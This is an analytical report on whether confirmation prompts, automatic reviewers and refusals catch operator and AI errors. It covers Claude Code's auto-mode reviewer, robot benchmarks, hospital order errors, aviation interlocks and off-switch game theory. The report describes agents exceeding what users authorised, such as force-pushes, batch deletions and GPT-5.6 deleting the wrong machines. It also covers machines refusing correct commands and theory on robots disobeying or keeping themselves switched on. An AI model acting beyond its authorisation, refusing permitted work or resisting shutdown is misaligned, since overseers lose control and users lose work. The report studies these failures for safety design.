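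The miss rate is much less certain than the false-alarm rate. It was measured at 17% on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which the reviewer might also find harder to spot.

According to Anthropic, about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, have included at least one block by the reviewer since mid-May 2026. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful and doesn't slow down legitimate work, but the figure can't support both claims because it doesn't separate correct blocks from false alarms.

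### When a vague request counts as consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had correctly recognised a dangerous action, whether a deletion, a change to shared infrastructure or a "force-push", which overwrites a project's shared history. It then found what looked like permission in the conversation and did not check whether that permission covered the action.

For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of changes to a project. The agent decides to overwrite the history with a force-push, and the reviewer accepts this because the user asked for a cleanup. But the user never mentioned overwriting history and may not have known the agent would do it. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer took that approval to cover later actions too.

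Anthropic already instructs the reviewer that a request to clean up branches, which are parallel versions of a project, does not authorise deleting a batch of them. The reviewer still sometimes gets this wrong, and Anthropic reports that every change of wording it tried did more harm than good. A stricter reading of consent would presumably block more of the cleanups that users want.

Such checks are difficult to apply to ordinary speech because people leave out details they expect a colleague to fill in. An agent that demanded an explicit order for every step would be of little use. A car's pedal sensor doesn't have this problem because pressing a pedal leaves no details to fill in.

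This also limits how well the reviewer can catch the operator's own mistakes. The reviewer compares the agent's action with the user's words, so it is best at catching an agent that departs from them. If a developer confuses two servers and clearly orders the agent to wipe the wrong one, that order is the consent the reviewer checks for. A block rule or the server's status might still stop the command, but only if the reviewer has some fact that contradicts the order.

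### Comparing flagged sessions

In August 2026 Anthropic reported how auto mode had performed in real use. It examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had already flagged for review, from accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database, for example, rated 7 for severity.

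Harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested. The direction of the gap is consistent with Anthropic's experiment on 1,053 paid testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked.

The comparison is still weak evidence that auto mode caused the difference. Anthropic was testing its own product, and users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Auto mode did not become the default until August, so people who used it in May had chosen it or worked for a company that had. They may have been more experienced, or may have kept their riskiest work for manual approval.

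The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, which can mislead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each mode produced 10 seriously harmful sessions out of 100,000. If the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto sessions, the harmful shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. To rule out something like this, Anthropic would have to publish how many sessions ran in each mode and how many it flagged. A trial that assigned willing users to one mode or the other would be better evidence.

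### The same motion in two scenes

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, such as the π0.5 model in the HABIT experiments. These are learned policies that take camera images and an instruction in words and output movements. Their developers train them mainly to imitate demonstrations, which show how to do a task but not when to refrain from doing it.

Such a policy's caution is easy to misjudge, because a robot that fails to put a metal bowl in a microwave may have recognised the danger or may simply be bad at handling bowls. *HazardArena* (2026) separates the two with pairs of scenes that have the same layout and call for the same movements, but where the action is safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. For the restaurant robot, a pair might consist of the same dance beside an empty box and beside a pot of boiling broth.

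A simple calculation shows why the pairs are useful. Let *s* be the share of safe scenes in which the policy completes the task, and *u* the share of unsafe scenes in which it does so. If clumsiness affects both scenes equally, 1 − *u*/*s* measures how much the danger itself holds the policy back. The three policies below are invented:

| Policy | Completes the safe task (*s*) | Completes the unsafe task (*u*) | Restraint (1 − *u*/*s*) |
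|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Skilled | 90% | 60% | 33% |
| Timid | 30% | 3% | 90% |

A test made up only of unsafe scenes would rank the clumsy policy above the skilled one, even though the clumsy policy ignores danger. The timid policy completes few of the safe tasks, though it otherwise looks excellent. If it fails to complete them because it refuses them, it would be useless in a kitchen. The safe scene in each pair therefore also tests for false refusals.

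Half of the scenes in such pairs are unsafe by design, but unsuitable commands are much rarer in real use. Even a good result on these pairs would therefore not show how often a robot's refusals would be correct in a restaurant.

Impossible commands need a separate test. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) examines how these models respond when an instruction assumes something that conflicts with the scene. Such commands can be dangerous because the robot may do something else instead, as GPT-5.6 did when it could not find the virtual machines it was told to delete.

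### Where to put the refusal

*HazardArena* tries two remedies. One is a separate vision-language model that acts as a safety layer while the robot is running. The other is further training of the policy on automatically generated examples in which the right response to an unsafe instruction is to refuse. Engineers can test and replace a separate layer without retraining the robot, but the layer has to recognise the danger from the same camera images as the policy. A policy that has learned to refuse needs no extra model, but it may learn the wrong cue, like the HABIT policy that waited for a gesture when nobody was there.

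*An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes several other designs. RationalVLA adds a special output with which the model can reject an unsafe or invalid command before any movement begins. GPI estimates its own confidence, and when that is low it can pause, ask for help or make a new plan. SafeVLA gives physically hazardous behaviour a cost during training. In its usual form, the training problem is to

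maximise E[Σ *r*ₜ] subject to E[Σ *c*ₜ] ≤ *d*,

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, *c*ₜ is the cost, and *d* is the permitted total. The limit applies to an average. If a collision costs 1 and *d* is 0.01, a policy that collides once in 100 runs meets it. This lowers the overall rate of accidents but does not establish that any particular command is safe, so it cannot provide single-error tolerance.

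Refusing is simplest before the robot has moved. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) tests commands that have to end partway through by having the model take over a task in an intermediate state. Some models carried on with the prohibited task, while others left it unfinished but did something unsafe, such as dropping a bottle the robot was holding. A score based only on whether the robot completed the forbidden task would count the dropped bottle as a success, so the evaluation also tracks physical events. The right response depends on the robot's state when it has to stop. A robot with an empty gripper can simply stop, but one holding a full bottle has to keep its grip or put the bottle down first.

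## Does asking the operator to confirm catch the mistake?

Most software responds to a doubtful command by showing a confirmation prompt, which asks the operator whether to go ahead, rather than by refusing the command. A prompt is easy to build and leaves the decision with the person who gave the command. It prevents harm only if that person reads it and notices something they missed the first time. Experiments with software testers and hospital clinicians have measured how often people do this.

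### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement about auto mode included a controlled study of permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

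The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode's reviewer model blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same. A decline in attention from answering many prompts is called approval fatigue.

The 13.6% is a poor estimate of what developers catch at work. Nothing in the test environment belonged to the testers. A developer who sees a command to delete a folder may remember that the folder holds the only copy of last month's work, but a tester has no such memory and nothing to lose. But people who know someone is evaluating them may also take more care than usual.

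Low stakes are a less convincing explanation for the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were just as low at the first prompt. But bored testers may tire sooner than developers with something to lose. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. If not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

The announcement gives no figures for how often the testers or the reviewer blocked harmless commands in this study, and someone who refused every command would have scored 100%. The dangerous commands also appeared to come from the agent, so the study measured whether people catch a machine's error rather than their own. Willison accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe, but noted that the reviewer still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted independent confirmation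 of Anthropic's wider security claims.

### Why users reject plans more often

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone can't distinguish careful users from careless ones, though Anthropic reads it as a sign that many users click through by reflex. Most prompts concern routine commands that deserve approval. If 1 in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user who refused only those would approve 99.9%.

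Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they do not accept everything. Plans appear less often than permission prompts, come at a natural pause, and describe the work in ordinary language, so people may well read them more closely. But users can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach or want to add something, while a permission prompt for a command that lists files gives them little to disagree with. To find out whether people catch more dangers in plans, researchers would have to plant a dangerous step in some of them, as the vendor did with permission prompts.

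Even an operator who reads the plan carefully can check only what it contains. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A plan to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3 would have given the GPT-5.6 user no reason to expect the loss of work on machines 5, 6 and 7.

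### The right order in the wrong record

Better evidence about people's own mistakes comes from hospitals, where clinicians order drugs and tests through software. The open patient record works like a mode, because it determines which patient an order applies to. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, describe a team that let a patient in cardiac arrest die without treatment because someone had accidentally opened another patient's record, which contained a "do not resuscitate" order.

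Researchers count wrong-patient orders by searching the order log for cases where a clinician places an order, cancels it within ten minutes, and places it for a different patient within the next ten. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) confirmed that 170 of 223 such cases, or 76%, were wrong-patient orders. They estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 wrong-patient orders in 2009. The earlier estimate, based on voluntary reports, was about nine a year at an average hospital, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*.

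The method misses errors that clinicians don't notice, which is a limitation for studying mode confusion. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) explain in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* that it captures errors clinicians catch and correct before they reach the patient. A clinician who never realizes that the wrong record is open doesn't cancel the order, so the search doesn't find it. The studies below therefore measure how well each remedy prevents errors that clinicians would otherwise have noticed within minutes, and they may overstate or understate its effect on other errors.

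### Clicking, waiting and retyping

Between December 2010 and June 2011, Adelman and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group saw the patient's name, sex and age when they opened the order screen, and had to click once to confirm them. Another group had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before they could open the screen. A control group ordered as usual.

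The click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and retyping reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%). *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports an eight-week project that also used retyping, in which these errors fell by 35%.

Retyping probably works in two ways. A clinician who copies the details from the screen has to read them, which a click does not require. A clinician who types the details from memory enters those of the patient they have in mind, which will not match if another patient's record is open. This second case compares the operator's belief with the actual state, as a mode check needs to do. A coding tool could do the same by asking a developer to type the name of the database to be wiped. The tool should not display the name, because the developer could then copy it without thinking.

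A forced pause also helped. *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) studied five emergency departments where clinicians had to confirm the patient's identity at the start of each ordering session, after a 2.5-second delay. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30% immediately, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders according to NEJM Journal Watch. Clinicians were not assigned at random, but the reduction held up when the researchers used hospital inpatients as a comparison group.

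Two years later the rate was still 24.8% lower than before. This suggests that approval fatigue is not inevitable, or at least that it can develop slowly. Unlike the testers, the clinicians had real patients and saw one prompt per ordering session rather than one per action, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences.

Each prompt took an average of 4.2 seconds, and preventing one error took about 1,300 prompts, or 1.5 hours of physicians' time.

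### Fewer records or a familiar face

Limiting clinicians to one open record should help if they place orders in the wrong record because several are open. An earlier study attributed most wrong-patient orders to interruptions, after which clinicians sometimes stayed in the record they had switched to. Weatherford and colleagues recount that US safety guidance in 2016 recommended allowing only one open record at a time.

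*Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019) tested the advice to limit how many patient records clinicians can have open at once. The trial randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians at a New York health system to work with one open record or up to four, and covered about 4.5 million ordering sessions. The rate of sessions with a wrong-patient order was 90.7 per 100,000 in the one-record group and 88.0 in the four-record group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

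Clinicians who could open four records had only one open in 66% of their sessions, which made any benefit of the limit harder to detect. But in the emergency departments, about two-thirds of this group's sessions involved more than one record, and error rates were still nearly equal, at 157.8 with the limit and 161.3 without it. The limit also led some clinicians to use a colleague's login or give orders verbally. The updated guidance no longer recommends the limit, which does not show clinicians when the one record they have open is the wrong one.

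A photograph of the patient in the record can show clinicians that they are ordering for the wrong person, without asking them to confirm anything. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, examined about 2.56 million orders from a Boston emergency department. Clinicians placed 186 wrong-patient orders per 100,000 when the record had no photograph and 133 when it did. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients and other factors, the photograph was associated with 43% lower odds of an error.

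Staff did not choose at random which patients to photograph. They photographed the sickest patients less often, and those patients had fewer wrong orders to begin with, so the raw figures probably understate the benefit. Other unmeasured differences could make the figures overstate it. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found a similar association in a children's hospital system, with 40% lower odds of these events.

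Adelman later led a trial comparing patient photographs that interrupt the clinician with ones that don't. According to its registration at Montefiore Einstein, the trial randomly assigned clinicians in one of its two record systems to see no photograph, a photograph in the banner at the edge of the screen, a photograph in a pop-up that they had to click, or both. All three versions reduced wrong-patient orders, according to *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety*, a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The banner did about as well as the pop-up, and using both gave no significant further improvement.

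If displaying a patient's photograph works as well as also requiring a click to confirm it, the benefit comes mainly from the information. The photograph shows who the order is for, so a clinician who expected a different patient has a reason to stop. Airline pilots often overlooked the labels that showed their autopilot's mode, but a face is easier to recognise than a short code.

A prompt for a coding agent could likewise show the consequence of a command instead of its text. A command to delete $HOME looks harmless to someone who thinks the variable points to a temporary folder. A prompt that said "Delete 214,000 files, including everything in Documents" would contradict that belief. The software would have to list the affected files using the same shell that will run the command, or the prompt could repeat the agent's error.

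### Was the Hawaii missile alert a wrong click?

Many prompts fail even when the operator reads them, because they ask only whether the operator meant to give the command. That question can catch a slip, but after a mode error or a context mismatch the operator will truthfully answer yes, because they still hold the false belief that led them to give the command. A false missile alert in Hawaii shows how much this distinction matters.

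At 8:05 a.m. on January 13, 2018, a supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency began an unannounced drill by playing a recording over the phone to three warning officers. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but also wrongly included "This is not a drill." Two minutes later, one officer picked a live alert from a menu that also contained test alerts. The software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The officer clicked "yes", and phones across the state received a warning of an incoming ballistic missile.

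*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) reports that the officer who sent Hawaii's false missile alert wrote in a statement shortly afterwards that they had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise" and had believed the attack was real. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted this explanation in its final report, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. State officials had instead told the public that the officer pushed the "wrong button" or chose the wrong menu item, an account that is still popular, according to the same newspaper's *HI-EMA worker believed state was under attack, FCC says*.

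The evidence for this account is incomplete. The officer refused to speak to the FCC, and Wiley cautioned that investigators could not fully judge whether the officer's statement was credible. Wiley noted that the officer correctly remembered the mistaken sentence. But an officer who knew it was a drill and clicked the wrong item could also have remembered that sentence.

The two accounts call for different prompts. If the officer meant to send a test, the prompt failed because it used the same words for tests and live alerts and did not show the message again. A prompt that read "Send a missile warning to every phone in Hawaii" would probably have stopped them. If the officer believed a missile was coming, that prompt would have described what they wanted to do. Only information about the missile itself could have changed their answer. US Pacific Command, the military headquarters the supervisor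 was imitating on the phone, already knew there had been no launch.

Wiley found that other agencies commonly keep live alerts in a separate application or behind a separate choice at login, and that other alert software marks the test system with colours or watermarks. Hawaii asked its supplier to separate live and test alerts more clearly. Clearer separation would help an officer who slips or is confused about which system is active, but not one who is sure that the emergency is real.

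### A second person

The other officers who heard the recording said they had recognised it as an exercise. Any of them could have stopped the alert, but no rule required the officer at the terminal to consult a colleague or supervisor. The day supervisor had misunderstood who the drill was for and was not in position to supervise it. The people in the room first learned the alert had gone out when the officer's phone sounded at 8:08.

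Hawaii then began requiring two qualified officers to sign in and validate every alert and test. It also prepared a correction message in advance. In January, the agency had taken 13 minutes to announce the false alarm on social media and 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*.

A second person helps most when the two people's errors are independent. Suppose that each would miss a wrong command with probability *m*, and that with probability *s* both hold the same false belief and approve it. The probability that the command gets through is

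*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*².

If *m* is 10% and the two never share a false belief, 1% of wrong commands get through. If they share one in only 5% of cases, about 6% get through. In Hawaii, all the officers heard the same recording, and a more misleading one might have fooled them all, so a second officer who phones Pacific Command adds more protection than one who listens to the same recording.

The tester study offers a rare measurement of two reviewers checking the same commands. The table follows from Anthropic's published counts:

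| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic reviewer blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automatic reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the model reviewer allowed. They would have blocked about 16 if their errors had been independent of the model's, so the commands that got past the model were apparently harder for people too. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, a very small gain for the attention of 1,053 people.

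A second person's approval can also become a habit. Hawaii's rule covers tests, which are far more common than missile attacks, so an officer may validate hundreds of harmless messages before one that matters.

### Asking less often

If operators' attention runs out, a machine should ask them to confirm only the commands that need it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a coding agent's user already has two jobs, doing their own work and supervising the agent, and that the agent produces output faster than anyone can review it. They recommend pausing at important points, training people to recognise their own fatigue, and rotating reviewers.

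Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to estimate how often an agent should ask. A language model scored 125 coding actions for risk, and software sent those above a cutoff to a simulated human reviewer. The probability that this reviewer catches a dangerous action after *n* prompts is

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)),

where *C* is the number of prompts the reviewer can handle before tiring. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th prompt, half of the dangerous actions at the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th onwards. Turan varied the cutoff to find the safest share of actions to ask about:

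| Prompts before tiring (*C*) | Safest share to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking about everything is worse in each case because confirming harmless actions uses up attention the operator needs for dangerous ones. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and that no people took part. The actions were also unusually difficult, so the safest shares of actions to ask about are much higher than they would be in ordinary work.

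Turan's reviewer starts by catching everything and never falls below 20%, but the tester study suggests that real catch rates start far lower, since the testers caught only about 17% even early in a session. At rates like theirs, rationing prompts could raise the catch rate from about 5% to 17% for the commands that still trigger one. The other commands would run without review, so rationing would improve overall safety only if the remaining prompts covered more than 5/17, or about 30%, of the dangerous commands. Most dangerous commands would get through with or without rationing, so the prompts themselves also need to improve.

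It is also difficult to choose which commands should require confirmation. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. It labeled 87 of them safe as the pragmatic reviewer, but only 45 as the cautious one. Claude Code leaves most of these decisions to its automatic reviewer, and goes back to asking the user after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

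Low catch rates also narrow the range of probabilities in which a question is worth asking. In the earlier example with a harm of 1,000 units, a question that prevented half the harm was the best choice when the probability of an unsuitable command was between 0.2% and 3.8%. If the question prevents only 16% of the harm, as the single click did in the hospital trial, the range shrinks to between 0.6% and 2.3%. If it prevents 5%, the testers' rate after 50 prompts, the range disappears. The machine should then run the command if the probability that it is unsuitable is below 2% and refuse it above that.

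## What happens when the machine refuses a command that was right?

A machine that refuses a doubtful command doesn't depend on a tired person reading a prompt. But it will sometimes refuse a correct command, and the refusal can do harm. Two airliners crashed after their automation blocked commands the pilots needed, and an ethics board stopped a hospital trial because an alert had kept drugs from patients.

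### Warsaw: waiting for both wheels

After the crash of Air Canada 621, investigators wanted spoilers that could not rise until the wheels were spinning. The Airbus A320 later had an interlock of this kind. Its ground spoilers rose only if each main landing gear leg carried at least 6,300 kilograms or the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots. Its thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft, worked only with both legs loaded. Deploying either device in flight can cause a crash.

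On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa A320 with 70 people on board approached Warsaw in heavy rain. Other crews had reported sudden changes of wind, so the pilots flew about 20 knots faster than usual. They also banked slightly to the right against a crosswind, and the right wheels touched down well before the left. The table follows the flight data in the official report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) transcribed:

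| Seconds after the right wheels touched | Event | Runway left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right wheels touch | 2,030 m |
| 4 | Crew has commanded full reverse thrust | 1,690 m |
| 9 | Left wheels touch, and the interlock releases the spoilers and reversers | 1,275 m |
| 11 | Spoilers fully up | 1,120 m |
| 13 | Wheel brakes begin to work | 970 m |
| 14 | Reversers at full power | 900 m |
| 31 | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots | 0 m |

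The aircraft hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the runway, and one pilot and one passenger died. The crew had believed that both sets of wheels were down. They had no way to override the interlock, even in an emergency.

A rough calculation using the report's average deceleration of about 2.1 metres per second squared shows how much the delay mattered. When the right wheels touched, the aircraft was moving at 87.5 metres per second and needed 87.5² / (2 × 2.1), or about 1,820 metres, to stop. It had 2,030 metres of runway left. By the time the left wheels touched, it needed about 1,490 metres and had 1,275. The 1,820-metre estimate is optimistic because the wings were still carrying much of the weight, which weakens the wheel brakes, and the spoilers and reversers take a few seconds to deploy.

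According to the report, the crew's decisions were the cause, but the design of the braking systems limited what they could do. The crew landed with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit and could still have abandoned the landing. The interlock's conditions were only indirect evidence that the aircraft had landed. Requiring evidence from both legs presumably protects against a faulty sensor in flight, but it also lets one lightly loaded leg hold back the brakes on the ground.

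### Dubai: a switch that did nothing

In a go-around, pilots abandon a landing and climb away. On the Boeing 777, the pilot normally starts one by pressing a switch on the thrust levers, and the autothrottle then pushes the levers forward. The aircraft disables the switch once the wheels touch the runway. According to US guidance, starting an automatic go-around after touchdown is "not required or appropriate".

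On August 3, 2016, Emirates flight 521 floated a long way down a runway at Dubai with 300 people on board, and the commander decided to go around. The right wheels had touched the runway about two and a half seconds before he pressed the switch, but neither pilot had noticed. The Air Accident Investigation Sector's *Runway Impact during Attempted Go-Around* (2020), the official report, describes what followed:

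| Seconds after the press (approximate) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The switch has no effect, and the engines stay at idle |
| 4 | The aircraft lifts off on its remaining speed |
| 8 | The commander calls for the landing gear to come up, about the last moment when full thrust could have saved the flight |
| 15 | The commander pushes the thrust levers forward by hand |
| 18 | The aircraft hits the runway |

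Everyone on board got out, but a firefighter died when a fuel tank exploded.

The refusal created mode confusion. In the state diagrams for the cruise control, a button press normally changes both the machine's state and the operator's belief about it. Here the press changed only the belief, so the pilots thought the autothrottle was in its go-around mode while the display still showed "IDLE". No alert sounded, and neither pilot looked at the mode label.

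Other crews might well have failed to notice too that the thrust had not increased. When Emirates examined 194 of its go-arounds, crews had left less than four seconds between moving the flaps and raising the landing gear in 39% of them, which the airline considered too short to check the thrust. Its only training exercise with the disabled switch started with the autothrottle off, and the pilot knew the switch would not respond. Of the two pilots, only the commander had done this exercise. The manuals also did not mention that the switch can stop working before touchdown, once the aircraft has been below two feet for more than three seconds.

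The switch became available again as soon as the aircraft rose above two feet, but the earlier press no longer counted. The commander would have had to press it again, and he had no reason to think he needed to. Storing the command until the aircraft could carry it out might have saved this flight, but it would be dangerous in other machines. If a robot refuses to dance because a table is too close, it should not start dancing ten minutes later when someone moves the table.

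The investigators agreed with Boeing that alerts close to touchdown distract pilots, but they recommended a warning for when a crew commands a go-around and the thrust is too low for it. This warning would not disturb an ordinary landing, in which no one commands a go-around. The Air Accident Investigation Sector listed the crew's failure to monitor their instruments as a cause and the missing alerts as contributing factors.

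The G1's success code for a blocked "stand up" command can mislead a program in the same way.

### The drug alert that an ethics board stopped

Taking the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can cause bleeding. A randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals tested an alert that blocked an order for one drug if the patient was already taking the other. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe the alert as a nearly hard stop. Clinicians could override it only by telephoning the pharmacist or by recording that the antibiotic was meant to prevent one kind of pneumonia.

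Nearly 2,000 clinicians took part. For those in the control group, the computer let the order through and a pharmacist telephoned to warn them, which was the usual practice. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes:

| | Blocking alert | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that triggered the alert, or would have | 194 | 148 |
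| Desired responses | 57% | 13.5% |

The university's ethics board had doubted whether it was ethical to withhold such a promising alert from the control group. It later ended the trial early because the alert had interfered with the treatment of four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it preventively. The other two received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. None of the four was harmed, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system.

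At the control group's response rate, about 85 fewer of the 194 alerts shown to clinicians would have had the desired result, so the alert changed about 21 responses for each treatment it disrupted. On these figures, the alert was worthwhile if disrupting a treatment does less than about 21 times the harm of letting one such order through. We can't tell from the trial whether it does, because nobody had reviewed how many patients bled after taking both drugs.

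The measure of success was also flawed, because it counted a clinician's decision to give up on a drug the patient urgently needed as a desired response, just like a decision to avoid a dangerous combination. The same problem arises whenever designers judge a check by how often people give in to it.

The wording of the alert may have contributed to the delays. It instructed clinicians with an urgent need for the antibiotic to call the pharmacy, but gave those ordering warfarin only the option of stopping the antibiotic first. These instructions did not fit a patient who needed both drugs, although the clinician could still have called the pharmacy.

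The desired responses were most common in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end. Even a block can lose some of its effect as people get used to it.

### When the robot takes control back

A machine can also override an operator by changing modes itself. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) tested this with a wheeled robot in a mock search-and-rescue mission. Twelve operators sent the robot to several rooms in a university building and recorded the victims (stuffed animals) and hazard signs they found. They could steer it by hand or give it a destination and let it drive itself. In one condition only the operator could switch between these modes, while in another a software controller could also switch when the robot seemed to be making poor progress.

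The controller measured progress by comparing the robot's movement with an expert planner's route to its destination. But some operators steered closer to a sign to read it, and others had to manoeuvre past a box that was not on the map. The controller misclassified this as poor performance and switched the robot to driving itself. The operators had not finished, so they switched back.

| | Only the operator could switch | Operator and controller could switch |
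|---|---|---|
| Mode switches per trial | 9.1 | 15.1 |
| Switches made by the controller | None | 3.4 |
| Time to finish | 328 seconds | 350 seconds |

The difference in time was not statistically significant. Trials with more interventions did take longer, possibly because the interventions slowed people down or because the controller intervened more for people who were already struggling. Participants said they generally trusted the controller but sometimes found it intrusive.

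The same controller had improved performance and reduced the operators' workload in an earlier simulation. Operators there had little reason to leave the planned route, so the controller's assumption about what they wanted was usually right.

Chiou and colleagues compare two situations that both look like a complete lack of progress. In one, the robot stands idle because its operator is busy with another task. In the other, the operator is reversing the robot out of a corner where it is stuck. If the software takes control, it helps in the first situation but may cause a collision in the second. The researchers had given their controller a rule for reversing, but none for an operator who wanted to read a sign. They suggest predicting the operator's intention, explaining each switch, and letting the person and the software negotiate who should have control.

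### When would a perfect assistant disobey?

Theorists have asked whether a machine that wants only what its user wants should obey that user. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot that is considering an action. The action is worth *U* to a person, but the robot does not know *U*. It has three choices:

- act at once, which is worth *U*;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
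- propose the action and wait, so that the person either allows it, which is worth *U*, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

Let π(*U*) be the probability that the person allows an action of value *U*. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two choices is

Δ = E[π(*U*) *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0).

If the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones, Δ is never negative. The robot then has no reason to disable its off switch, however confident it is, because the person stops it only when stopping is better.

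People make mistakes, though. Suppose that a restaurant robot thinks a dance would be worth 10 points if it goes well and −50 if it hits someone, and that the person judges wrongly with probability ε in either case:

| Robot's confidence that the dance will go well | Value of dancing at once | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if ε is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 9 − 14ε | 36% |
| 99% | 9.4 | 9.9 − 10.4ε | 5% |
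| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10ε | No error rate |

The more certain the robot is, the fewer human errors it should tolerate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. Their own model is more favourable to people than this table, because in it people are less likely to make mistakes when more is at stake.

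A machine may be certain and wrong, which is dangerous here. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot dealing with a person who is not fully rational will leave its off switch working only if it is somewhat uncertain about what the person wants. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot that is too uncertain would defer too often to be of much use.

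In the off-switch game, the robot proposes an action and the person judges it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) reverses these roles, so the person gives orders and the robot decides whether to follow them. One of its examples is a child who accidentally turns on a car's manual driving mode.

Each possible action *a* has measurable features φ(*a*), such as its speed or its distance from a guest. Its value is θ·φ(*a*), where the weights θ express how much the person cares about each feature. The person knows θ and the robot does not. The person gives order *o* with a probability proportional to

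exp(θ·φ(*o*)/β).

If β is close to 0, the person nearly always gives the best order, while a very large β makes the orders almost random. The robot estimates θ from the orders it has received so far and takes the action that looks best under this estimate. The "autonomy advantage" is the average value of the robot's actions minus the average value of the orders.

A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. Milli and colleagues prove that if a robot's model is correct and it acts on the average of its beliefs about θ, it does at least as well on average as the obedient robot, and better unless the person always gives the best order. As it learns, it comes to follow only the best orders.

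A machine that refuses orders can, at best, prevent the losses from the operator's errors. If 5% of orders are wrong and each wrong order loses 10 points, a machine that refuses every wrong order and no right ones saves only half a point per order on average. So a careful operator has little to gain from a machine that disobeys, and can still lose from its mistakes.

### When the model leaves something out

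The proof assumes that the robot's model contains exactly the features that matter to the person. If one is missing, the robot disobeys more than it should and may do worse than a robot that always obeys. If the model has extra features, the robot is more obedient but still does better than one that always obeys.

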